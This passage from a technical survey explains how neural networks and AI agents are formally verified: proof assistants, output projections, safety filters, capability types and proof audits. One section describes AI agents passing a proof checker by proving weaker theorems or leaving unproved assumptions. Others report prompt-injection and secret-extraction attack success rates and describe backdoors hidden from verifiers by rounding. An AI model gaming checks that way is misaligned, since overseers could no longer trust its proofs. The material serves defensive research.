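where V is the volume of blood, kₐ the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. This rises to a peak at t\* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The property ψ is

> current concentration + C(D, t\*) ≤ C_safe.

For example, with kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the peak is about 0.32 · D/V. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 8, the network may choose D/V up to about 37.

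The proof that ψ is enough is by induction on the number of doses. The designers assume the interval between doses is at least t\*, so all earlier doses are past their peaks when a new one arrives. From then on, the earlier doses contribute no more than they do at that moment, and the new dose contributes at most its peak. By ψ, the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

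In Rocq this took about 1,200 lines and relied on large existing libraries for derivatives and limits. Marabou cannot handle the exponentials in ψ, so the specification replaces them with numbers slightly above and below, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between them. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou confirmed that it satisfies ψ. The researchers believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe forever.

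The guarantee is narrower than the theorem. The Rocq proof works for any positive kₐ and kₑ that differ, but Marabou checks the network only for particular values, such as the 3.5 and 4.5 above, so a patient with different rates needs another check. The check also covers only patients between the ages of 18 and 89 with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 degrees. Like `idle`, a network that always prescribes a zero dose satisfies the property but leaves the infection untreated.

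### Networks as typed programs in Lean

*TorchLean* takes the opposite approach and defines the network inside Lean. Its programs look much like PyTorch programs, but each *tensor*, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, has its shape in its type:

```
Tensor α scalar    = α
Tensor α (dim n s) = a function from {0, ..., n-1} to Tensor α s
```

Here α is the type of the individual numbers. Two rows of three real numbers have the type `Tensor Real (dim 2 (dim 3 scalar))`. If one layer returns 8 numbers and the next layer does not accept 8, the code does not compile.

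Some shape errors are hard to notice in ordinary libraries. Suppose a network scores three images for three classes, and the programmer wants to add one correction per class. If the library adds the corrections per image instead, the result still has three rows and three columns, but the scores are wrong. In TorchLean, the program has to state explicitly how it expands a list of corrections into a table.

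Lean then translates the program into a graph of basic operations. With real numbers, this graph is the mathematical function that theorems describe; with floating-point numbers, it is a program to run; and with intervals, it performs bound propagation. Users can therefore run the network in Lean and prove theorems about it without exporting it to ONNX in between. The developers have proved that the translation preserves results for a simple class of programs, but not yet for every program a user could write.

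The central theorem about training is that, for a graph G, input x and list of output weights s,

backprop(G, x, s) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ · s,

where ⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph computes and D⟦G⟧(x) is the table of its derivatives at x. With a single output and s = 1, the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient. Take y = x · z with z = x + 1, at x = 3. The direct route from x to y contributes z = 4, and the route through z contributes x = 3. The gradient is their sum, 7. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second instead of adding them would return 3, and the theorem excludes this mistake in graphs of any size. It assumes that the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct, and needs extra conditions for ReLU, which has no derivative at 0. Unlike Certigrad's theorem about averages, this one is an exact equality for graphs without randomness.

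### Replaying a verifier's bounds

Because the network is a Lean object, Lean can check a property of it without taking a verifier's word. The outside verifier supplies a certificate C, and the intended theorem about the checker has the form

> if check(G, Φ, C) = true, then Φ(⟦G⟧).

The certificate lists bounds for every node in the graph. The checker recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes that feed it, and rejects any claimed bounds that are tighter than its own. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, a checker using only intervals accepts bounds of 0 to 2 on y but rejects 0 to 1.5. A more elaborate certificate can divide the inputs into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 and give bounds for each half, but the checker must then also confirm that the halves cover all the inputs. A Lean proof shows that the interval rules never exclude a possible value, for the operations they support.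 The proofs for the tighter bounds based on straight lines cover only some operations.

The developers tried this on 30 problems from the verification competition, all about recognising handwritten digits.

| Method | Runs in | Proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.1 seconds |
| Straight lines | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.6 seconds |
| Straight lines with imported slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.2 seconds |
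| α-CROWN on an ordinary processor | outside program | 13 of 30 | 8.4 seconds |
| α-CROWN on a graphics processor | outside program | 13 of 30 | 7.7 seconds |

Importing the outside verifier's slopes made the Lean check faster but did not settle any more problems. The verifier's other seven results count as Lean results only if Lean replays their certificates.

Even the six results are weaker than theorems. *TorchLean* calls a result *proved* if Lean's kernel accepted a proof of it, and *checked* if a program written in Lean ran and gave a positive answer. The six results were checked using ordinary floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot inspect, so their trusted base includes Lean's compiler and the processor's arithmetic. The paper also reports a check of a simpler digit classifier, a single linear layer with 64 inputs. The classifier labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and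 the checker confirmed that 318 of those labels withstand small changes to the image. Each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average, so replaying a certificate can be very fast.

TorchLean also has its own floating-point numbers, defined bit by bit in Lean so that the kernel can check proofs about them, but they are extremely slow. The developers timed them on a neural controller paired with a *Lyapunov function*, a second network that assigns each state a number resembling stored energy. If this number keeps falling, the system settles down. One stage of the work searches for states where the number fails to fall and retrains the networks on them. A small run of this stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level numbers, roughly 80,000 times as long. The time went into running the program, not checking proofs. For anything large, developers will have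 to train with ordinary arithmetic and use the bit-level numbers only for a final check.

### The implementation gap

Both Vehicle and most of TorchLean's theorems treat a network as a function on real numbers. The network that runs uses floating-point numbers, and the distance between the two is the *implementation gap*. It can invalidate a correct proof. Consider this network for an input x between 0 and 1, with a speed limit of 5:

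```
a = ReLU(x + 10^16)
b = ReLU(a - 10^16)
speed = 1 + 1000 · (x - b)
```

With real numbers, b equals x, so the speed is always 1 and a verifier can prove that the limit holds. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, x + 10¹⁶ rounds to 10¹⁶, so b is 0 and the speed is 1 + 1000x. At x = 1 the vehicle would receive a command of 1,001.

Training is very unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but an attacker could build one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how Zombori and others built networks with backdoors that no verifier can detect if it ignores rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier has proved for real numbers, and it found some in ordinary networks too.

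Floating-point results depend on the order of the additions, which an ONNX file does not specify, so knowing the number format is not enough to close the gap. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, and its software may switch between algorithms for the same operation. Some systems also merge neighbouring layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which repeating a training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%, and another that found differences of 6% across a whole image recognition system, including the camera.

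One remedy is to verify the low-level code itself, but existing software verifiers scale poorly to programs of this size. Another is to round the network's parameters and calculations to integers, often 8-bit ones. The order of additions then no longer matters, but verifiers built for real numbers do not apply, and integers require quite different methods.

TorchLean bounds the rounding error. It proves that each basic operation on its bit-level numbers gives the exact result rounded to the nearest representable number, as long as nothing overflows. From this, a designer can calculate how far a whole network's output may be from its value in real arithmetic, and leave a margin for the difference. If the error in the car's controller is at most 0.01, a proof that the quantity in ψ stays below 1.24 in real arithmetic is enough to show that it stays below 1.25 when the network runs. The user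 must still assume that the actual chip matches the bit-level model, and TorchLean requires that assumption to be written into the theorem. The proofs also don't cover graphics processor code. For example, there is a Lean proof that FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step in transformers, gives the same result as the ordinary formula, but it applies to mathematical descriptions of the two, not to the code that runs.

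### Certified checkers for Marabou's proofs

Vehicle's remaining weak point is that it relies on Marabou's answers being correct. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a conclusion that no counterexample exists may depend on a huge number of cases. Marabou can record a proof of that conclusion for a separate program to check.

The proof uses a fact about linear inequalities that Gyula Farkas discovered: if a set of them has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Suppose Marabou has to show that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never reaches 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. In the case x ≥ 0, the network reduces to y = x, and a counterexample would need

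y − x = 0, x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1.5.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. The certificate for this case is the three multipliers, all equal to 1. Finding multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A complete proof contains a set of multipliers for every case and shows that the cases cover every possibility.

Marabou's proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make it accept a wrong proof. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, which calculates exactly and can also prove theorems about the checker. Cordeiro and colleagues report that exact arithmetic makes this checker slower, and they suggest writing several versions that trade speed against precision.

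Vehicle can already export specifications to Imandra, but it states the network's property there as an axiom. Daggitt and colleagues plan to import Marabou's proofs as well. They expect the same to work in Isabelle, where a user could replace the assumption about an unspecified network with a definition of the actual network and a checked proof that it satisfies ψ. Isabelle's kernel would then check the whole argument that the car stays on the road, starting from the network's parameters, though still in real arithmetic. Isabelle would need to represent the network itself, so the method would again be limited to networks small enough for it to handle.

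## Guarantees that hold for every value of the parameters

A proof about one trained network has to be redone after retraining, and verifiers can't handle very large networks. Designers can avoid both problems by proving a property that holds for every choice of parameters.

Write f(θ, x) for the output of a network with parameters θ on input x, and Q(x, y) for the condition that y is an acceptable output on input x. A verifier proves

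> for every x, Q(x, f(θ₀, x)),

where θ₀ stands for the particular parameters that training produced. The stronger statement is

> for every θ and every x, Q(x, f(θ, x)).

For an ordinary network this is almost always false, because some setting of the parameters will produce a forbidden output. The designer can instead add a fixed function g after the network and prove

> for every x and every y, Q(x, g(x, y)).

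Substituting f(θ, x) for y gives the guarantee for the combined program, whatever θ is. The proof does not involve the network, so it is as short for a trillion parameters as for two. The function `control`, which clamps a speed to between −5 and 5, is one such g. A badly trained agent may be useless, but it will still satisfy Q. The remaining question is how much a fixed function can enforce.

### Output layers that enforce a constraint

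The most common g replaces an unacceptable output with the nearest acceptable one. If C(x) is the set of acceptable outputs on input x, the *projection* of y is

> Π(y) = the z in C(x) that makes ‖z − y‖ smallest.

For a single linear constraint a · z ≤ b, this works out as

> Π(y) = y − (max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖²) · a.

Suppose a network sets the power of two motors, and the battery can supply at most 10 units in total. Then a = (1, 1) and b = 10. If the network outputs (8, 6), the total is 4 too high, so the projection subtracts 2 from each value to give (6, 4). It leaves an output of (3, 4) unchanged.

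Several constraints are harder to satisfy together. If the first motor also needs at least 7 units, (6, 4) breaks the new constraint, and the nearest output that meets both is (7, 3). *CAffNet* (2026) describes an output layer for any number of linear constraints, which may depend on the input. The layer keeps the network's output if it meets them all. Otherwise it projects the output onto smaller groups of constraints, discards every result that breaks any of the others, and returns the closest remaining one. A theorem guarantees that the final output satisfies all the constraints.

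There is often no convenient formula for the nearest point that satisfies a curved constraint. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates the constraint by a linear one near the current output, moves the output part of the way towards satisfying it, and repeats. Under certain regularity conditions, this satisfies the original constraint to any tolerance the designer chooses. If the speed must stay below 5 and the tolerance is 0.01, the designer can enforce a limit of 4.99. Many developers instead penalise violations during training, but Goertzen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the network will satisfy the constraint once it is in use.

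Projection also works for classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives probability 0.6 to a forbidden class and 0.4 to the only allowed one. For an allowed class, *Casper* (2026) computes the nearest probabilities that put that class ahead by a small margin. With a margin of 0.02, the forbidden class gets 0.49 and the allowed class gets 0.51. The answer is then certain to be allowed, although the network's original output still favors the forbidden class.

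What does this cost in accuracy? *HardNet* (2024), which introduced a layer of this kind, proves that adding the constraint does not limit the network's expressive power. If C(x) is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, there is also a simple guarantee for each individual output. For any correct answer y\* that meets the constraint,

> ‖Π(y) − y\*‖ ≤ ‖y − y\*‖,

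so projecting never makes the error larger. If the correct setting of the motors is (6, 3), the projection reduces the error from 3.6 to 1. The constraint costs accuracy only where the training data violate it. If the recorded drivers used (7, 6), the projection raises the error from 1 to 2.2, but this is what the designer asked for.

The layer can also make training harder. Requests for (8, 6) and (9, 7) both become (6, 4), so they have the same loss, and its gradient does not show which is better. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) lists this kind of saturation at the boundary among the properties of HardNet's layer. It adds that researchers understand less well how close such networks come to the best possible solution.

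Some guarantees should be built into every layer rather than added after the last one. A network is *monotone* if raising an input never lowers the output. For example, a larger gap to the car in front should never lead to a lower speed. A designer can guarantee this by choosing activation functions that never decrease and using e^θ instead of θ as each weight, since e^θ is positive for every θ. However, if ReLU is the only activation function, a network with positive weights can represent only curves that bend upwards, so it cannot learn a speed that rises with the gap and levels off at 5.

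A *Lipschitz constant* limits how fast the output can change. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which a layer's weights W can stretch a difference between two inputs. If the program divides W by ‖W‖ whenever ‖W‖ exceeds 1, no layer stretches anything, and the whole network satisfies

> ‖f(θ, x) − f(θ, x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

for every θ. If the top class then leads the next by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/√2 can alter the answer. This gives local robustness around any input without branch and bound. But two inputs that are 0.1 apart can never have scores that differ by 1, even when the correct answers are completely different.

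### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Each of these constraints applies to a single output. Keeping the motors within the battery's limit does not prevent the vehicle from hitting a wall, because a collision depends on what happens after that output. To rule out a crash, g has to use a model of the world. Such a filter works like `guarded`, which lets an action through only if it passes a test, but the filter can switch to any safe fallback rather than only being able to stop.

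Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement for control software in the 1990s under the name *Simplex*. It combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one and a switch between them. The proof requires a set S of safe states such that, from any state in S, both the allowed actions and the fallback lead only to states in S. A system that starts in S then stays there forever, whatever the network proposes.

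Take a car with a stationary obstacle at distance d. The car has speed v, can accelerate at up to A and brake at B, and chooses a new action every T seconds. Let S contain the states in which it can still stop in time, where v²/2B ≤ d. The filter lets the network decide if

> v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/2B ≤ d.

The left side is the distance the car covers in one interval at full acceleration, plus the distance it then needs to stop. With v = 4 metres per second, A = 1, B = 2 and T = 0.5, this is about 7.2 metres. If the obstacle is further than that, the network may choose any acceleration up to A, and the car will still be in S at the next decision. If the obstacle is closer, the filter brakes.

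KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems like this one, in which a computer acts at intervals while speed and position change continuously. In 2014 Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method that turns a proved model into tests for the running system and produces a proof that the model covers any behaviour that passes them. One test checks the proposed action, as above. Another compares the measured motion with the model and fails if, for instance, the car slows down less than B implies. On an icy road, this failure shows that the theorem no longer applies, but it may come too late to stop the car.

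For a model with finitely many states, software can automatically compute the filter, called a *shield*. The shield blocks every action that might take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. For the robot on the loading dock, that set is {0, 1}, so the shield blocks the move from 1 to 2. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues combined shields with reinforcement learning so that an agent can learn by trial and error without trying the blocked actions.

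Like `guarded`, a filter needs a test that finishes in time and a safe fallback. Checking the car's inequality takes only a few multiplications, and braking is usually a safe fallback for a car, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a different one.

The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the state. If the sensor reports 8 metres when the obstacle is 6 metres away, the filter permits full acceleration. Half a second later the car is less than 4 metres from the obstacle and needs more than 5 to stop. A designer who knows the largest possible sensor error can subtract it from d, but this does not help if the sensor misses the obstacle.

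### An experiment with a proved filter

Much recent work applies filters to language models that act by calling software tools, for example to change a booking or issue a refund. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that gathers facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events before each call. The filter allows the call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check ran without an error. A requirement can depend on past events, such as whether the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The paper proves in Lean that the filter's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history.

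They tested it on two benchmarks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy, and the researchers turned the enforceable part of that policy into 45 rules. DTap mixes ordinary tasks with attacks meant to make the agent misbehave, either directly or through text it reads while working.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
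|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, the filter caused a small, statistically insignificant drop in completed tasks. But the agents rarely broke the formal rules, making 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The filter also identified the rule the agent had broken. When it refused calls without this information, the agents completed 68.9% of tasks.

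The DTap results look much worse because the agents could read data but not change it. Ordinary tasks that required a change failed, and part of the protection came from how little the agents could do. The fairest comparison is in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes. Agents completed about 75% of ordinary telecom tasks with or without the filter, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with it.

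A filter can also suggest a correction when it refuses a call. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend another 70, Lean can search for a smaller payment and prove that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. Lean found a correction for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran the search afterwards on recorded conversations, so the agents never received the corrections.

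A filter can also misread the state. In the experiment, a separate model decided whether the simulated customer had confirmed an action, and an audit found that it sometimes recorded confirmations wrongly. The theorem takes these records as given. It also covers only tool calls, so it cannot prevent harm from what the agent writes to the customer. In customer service and travel, attacks aimed at this kind of harm succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with the filter and 41.0% without it.

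### Plans that must type-check

A filter that checks one call at a time cannot take into account what the agent will do next. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* proposes that the model write out its whole plan as a small program, which a verifier checks before anything runs. The verifier can trace data through the plan and reject the plan if, for example, the contents of an email could reach an outside address. Text that the agent reads while carrying out the plan cannot add new steps, because the plan is already fixed.

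In a later talk, which AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) reproduces, Meijer expresses the idea in types. The model returns a pair, like `SafeSpeed`:

```
CheckedPlan = a pair (plan, p) where
    plan is a description of a program
    p is a proof that running plan is safe
```

The plan has to be a description because a checker can examine a description step by step, whereas Lean treats a finished program with side effects as a black box. If the plan reads a file and then acts on its contents, the proof has to cover everything the file could contain.

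Meijer gives an example of how such a proof can go wrong. A user asks the agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires that neither file exist afterwards. The agent's plan deletes every text file (`*.txt`). The plan meets the specification, so the verifier accepts it. To exclude this plan, the specification must also require that all other files stay unchanged. Meijer reports no measurements of how well agents work under this scheme.

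Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do have measurements, for a less ambitious property. Their agents write programs in Scala, a widely used language whose experimental type checker tracks *capabilities*, the values that give a program access to files, the network and so on. The type of a function lists the capabilities it can use. The system stores secret data in a wrapper that accepts only functions with an empty list:

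```
secret.map(text → length(text))          accepted
secret.map(text → send(network, text))   rejected
```

The agent can compute with the secret, but the result stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints the result, only the user sees the content. To summarise a secret report, for example, the agent's program can pass the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each went through 131 trials. In 120 of them, the agent worked on an ordinary task while one of ten hidden attacks tried to extract a secret. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets outright or under a pretext. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, no secret appeared in either agent's output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct results in 99.2% of cases and MiniMax M2.5 in 90.0%.

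Writing typed programs did not hurt performance much on ordinary benchmarks. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on τ²-bench than with normal tool calls. On a set of programming problems, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

This guarantee holds for every θ because the compiler checks the agent's program regardless of which model wrote it. Its trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the library that defines the wrapper, and the trusted model. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a Lean proof that a formal model of such a type system is sound, but the proof does not cover the compiler. Odersky and colleagues also do not claim to prevent timing leaks, where an agent reveals a bit of the secret by how long it takes, or damage by outside programs that the agent is allowed to start.

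### Safe steps and harmful plans

Rules for individual steps can all hold while the plan as a whole does damage. Suppose an agent is tidying a user's files under these rules:

- The agent may copy a file to any of the user's folders.
- The agent may delete a file if another copy exists, or if the file is in the temporary folder.

The agent copies `report.txt` to the temporary folder. It deletes the original, which is allowed because another copy exists. Then it deletes the copy, which is allowed because it is in the temporary folder. Every step obeys its rule, but no copy of the report remains. Odersky and colleagues describe the same problem with secrets, which an agent may read in one permitted step and send out in a later one.

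One remedy is to state what must remain true of the whole system, here that every document has at least one copy, and to check each step against that. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, build a framework on this principle. The parties agree on a constraint C and on a model of each tool, where D(i, s, s′) means that calling the tool with input i in state s may lead to state s′. With every call, the agent must supply a proof that

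> for every state s that satisfies C and looks to the agent like the present one, D(i, s, s′) holds for some s′, and every such s′ satisfies C.

The condition that some s′ exists excludes calls that the model does not cover, about which any claim would be trivially true.

In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. After committing 900 euros to a hotel, the agent can prove that a further booking of up to 1,100 euros stays within the budget, but no proof exists for one of 1,200. Nobody has to write a separate limit for each payment. Because the agent supplies the proof, the system, unlike an ordinary filter, can also use constraints that no program can decide in general. Between calls, the system runs its own control step, which can cancel the contract and refund the client before a deadline passes.

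The guarantee holds for any agent, even a malicious one, if the tool models are right and the agent can act only through those tools. It also holds for an agent that never finds a proof and so does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues formalised the framework in Lean, but say that researchers still need to evaluate whether agents can find the proofs in time and finish useful work at a reasonable cost.

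The party that receives a proof may not be allowed to see all the data behind it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, suggests translating the rule into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. "And" becomes addition, "or" becomes multiplication, and "equals" becomes the square of a difference. The rule that a payment must be 30 euros and go to account 7 or account 9 becomes

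> (amount − 30)² + (account − 7)² · (account − 9)² = 0.

A payment of 30 euros to account 9 gives 0, and one to account 8 gives 1. Existing cryptographic methods can produce a short certificate that such an equation holds, without revealing the private numbers in it. Gabbay's scheme is still a proposal, with an implementation in progress. A valid certificate would show only that the action meets the rule as translated. Gabbay stresses that it would not show that the rule was wise or the translation free of bugs.

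### Proofs that assume the model does its job

Some uses of a proof assistant with language models do not give a guarantee for every value of the parameters. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies *workflows*, which are written procedures that divide a task into steps for a model to carry out. Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish the preconditions of later ones. In one workflow, a step meant to confirm a bug fix had no access to the evidence it needed from an earlier step, and Lean reported the error before anyone ran the workflow.

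These proofs rest on an assumption about every step:

> if the precondition holds, then the model *can* produce an output for which the postcondition holds.

This is a weak claim about θ. It requires only that some possible output be good, whereas a safety property requires every possible output to be good. The difference grows with the length of the procedure. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

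Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed it, using five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average and the others 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the averages were 36.6% and 27.5%. The check seems useful for finding badly designed workflows, though three in each group is a small sample. The workflows that passed still failed on about four in ten programming problems on average, so passing the check is little help in predicting what a particular run will do.

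### Replacing the network with a program

The learned parameters can also disappear from the finished system. Training still produces a network, but people or software then extract an ordinary program that does the same job, verify the program, and run it in the network's place. For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the program would be

```
if x ≥ 0 then x else -x
```

The safety theorem is about the program, so nobody has to prove that the program agrees with the network. If the two differ, the agent may perform worse, but the theorem still holds.

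In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the inputs, to imitate a network. They extracted one tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both performed as well as the original networks. In 2019 He Zhu and colleagues combined extraction with a filter, keeping the network in control and using a verified program extracted from it as the fallback.

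Other researchers try to recover the algorithm inside the network instead of imitating its behaviour. MIPS, a system Eric Michaud and colleagues described in 2024, works on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory after each. It looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the memory, tabulates how they change from one item to the next, and searches for a short formula that fits the table. It produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including binary addition.

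All of these programs solve small problems whose inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a position or a digit. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector, which works on pixels, could easily be as long and as hard to verify as the network. For tasks that a short program can solve, extraction may soon be unnecessary, because a language model can write the program directly and a compiler can check it the same way it checks `control`.

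## Who writes the proofs, and where verified software has failed

A compiler can check `control` only if somebody has written the proof. For decades trained specialists did this work, and the labor it required kept verified software rare. The best-known examples are CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues report in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2020) that CompCert took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq. Ringer and colleagues report that the first proofs about seL4 took around 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Over 20 person-years, that is about two lines of C per specialist per working day.

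Early machine learning automated only a small part of this work. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained neural networks on CompCert's proofs to predict the next tactic. Their system, Proverbot9001, ran the most likely tactics in Coq, then used the remaining proof goals to predict the next ones. Together with existing solvers, it proved 138 of 501 test theorems (28%), compared with 7% for the solvers alone.

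Language models then improved quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed a person to act as project manager. The F\* team dates the real change to late 2025. Since then, its agents have written a verified garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, for the language OCaml. The collector and its proofs come to more than 100,000 lines, and the resulting C code can replace the standard collector in OCaml 4.14.0. The agents also wrote a verified version of TLS 1.3, a protocol for encrypted internet connections, that is about as long and can exchange data with the widely used library OpenSSL.

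Mathematical proofs have become longer still. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

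### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

An agent needs proofs about software, though, and much of that software already exists. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The project turned existing fuzz tests into theorems of the form

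> for every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

Fuzzing could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 test programs, each of which passes its input to some part of a library. Each program runs in a single thread, loads no outside code while running, and has a fixed amount of memory. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors and use a formal model of how Linux behaves. Rocq's kernel checked them, and the project took a few weeks.

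A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat, so some of the theorems are about repaired versions of the libraries. Claude found no proof for other test programs, and Anthropic is publishing those specifications as well.

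A comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the new method look better than it is. The seL4 proofs show that the system behaves correctly, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. A library for reading documents that treated every document as empty could satisfy the same theorem. The project proved more than this in a few cases. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib follows the published standard.

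In a four-week project, Google DeepMind verified more specific guarantees for the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the figure as about 6.5 million lines and reports that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

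Large programs still take longer. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy CPython, the standard implementation of Python, into Lean function by function and prove theorems about the copies. After 613,318 lines, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the project had covered 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

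### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is right about proofs, apart from bugs in the checker, but an agent can also produce a valid proof of a much weaker theorem than its user had in mind.

*A weak specification* is the simplest way for this to happen. F\*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* uses the example of a function `rev` that reverses a list, with the theorem

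> rev(rev(list)) = list.

This is true of reversal, but also of a function that returns the list unchanged. Lean's slides describe an AI system that translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved a similar theorem, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem rules out lost data, but two functions that copy the file would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a damaged file or one an attacker wrote.

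*An added assumption* can do more damage. F\* has the commands `assume` and `admit`, which let a programmer move on before finishing a proof. If an agent leaves one somewhere in 100,000 lines, the final theorem may depend on an unproved statement that may be false.

*An empty definition* is harder to notice, because the theorem itself looks right:

```
within_limit(v) = (v ≤ 5 or v > 5)

theorem: for every request, within_limit(control(request))
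```

The second line holds for every possible controller, though anyone who read only that line would take it for the speed limit. A theorem with an impossible condition, such as one about all requests that are both above 5 and below −5, also holds for every controller.

An agent can prove the wrong theorem without intending to deceive anyone. If its instructions are to keep trying until the checker accepts a proof, and the right theorem is hard to prove, it may find an easier one first.

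### Audits

The best protection is for a person to write the definitions and the theorem, and for the agent to supply only the proof. The F\* team calls this fixed standard a *rubric*. In one of its projects, experts wrote the interfaces between parts of the software as dependent types. An agent then made a change of 253 commits across hundreds of files, and the types ensured that the result was correct. People still had to check properties that the types left out, such as speed.

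Software can do some of the auditing. A compiler option in F\* turns every use of `assume` or `admit` into an error, and an auditor can check that the agent used this option and did not change the definitions. For Lean, a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new proof, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

If an agent has written some of the definitions, the F\* team recommends small proof-oriented tests. For `rev`, such a test asks for a proof that

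> rev([1, 2, 3]) = [3, 2, 1].

No such proof exists for a function that returns its input unchanged. The test covers only one list, but a person can see immediately that it matches what they meant.

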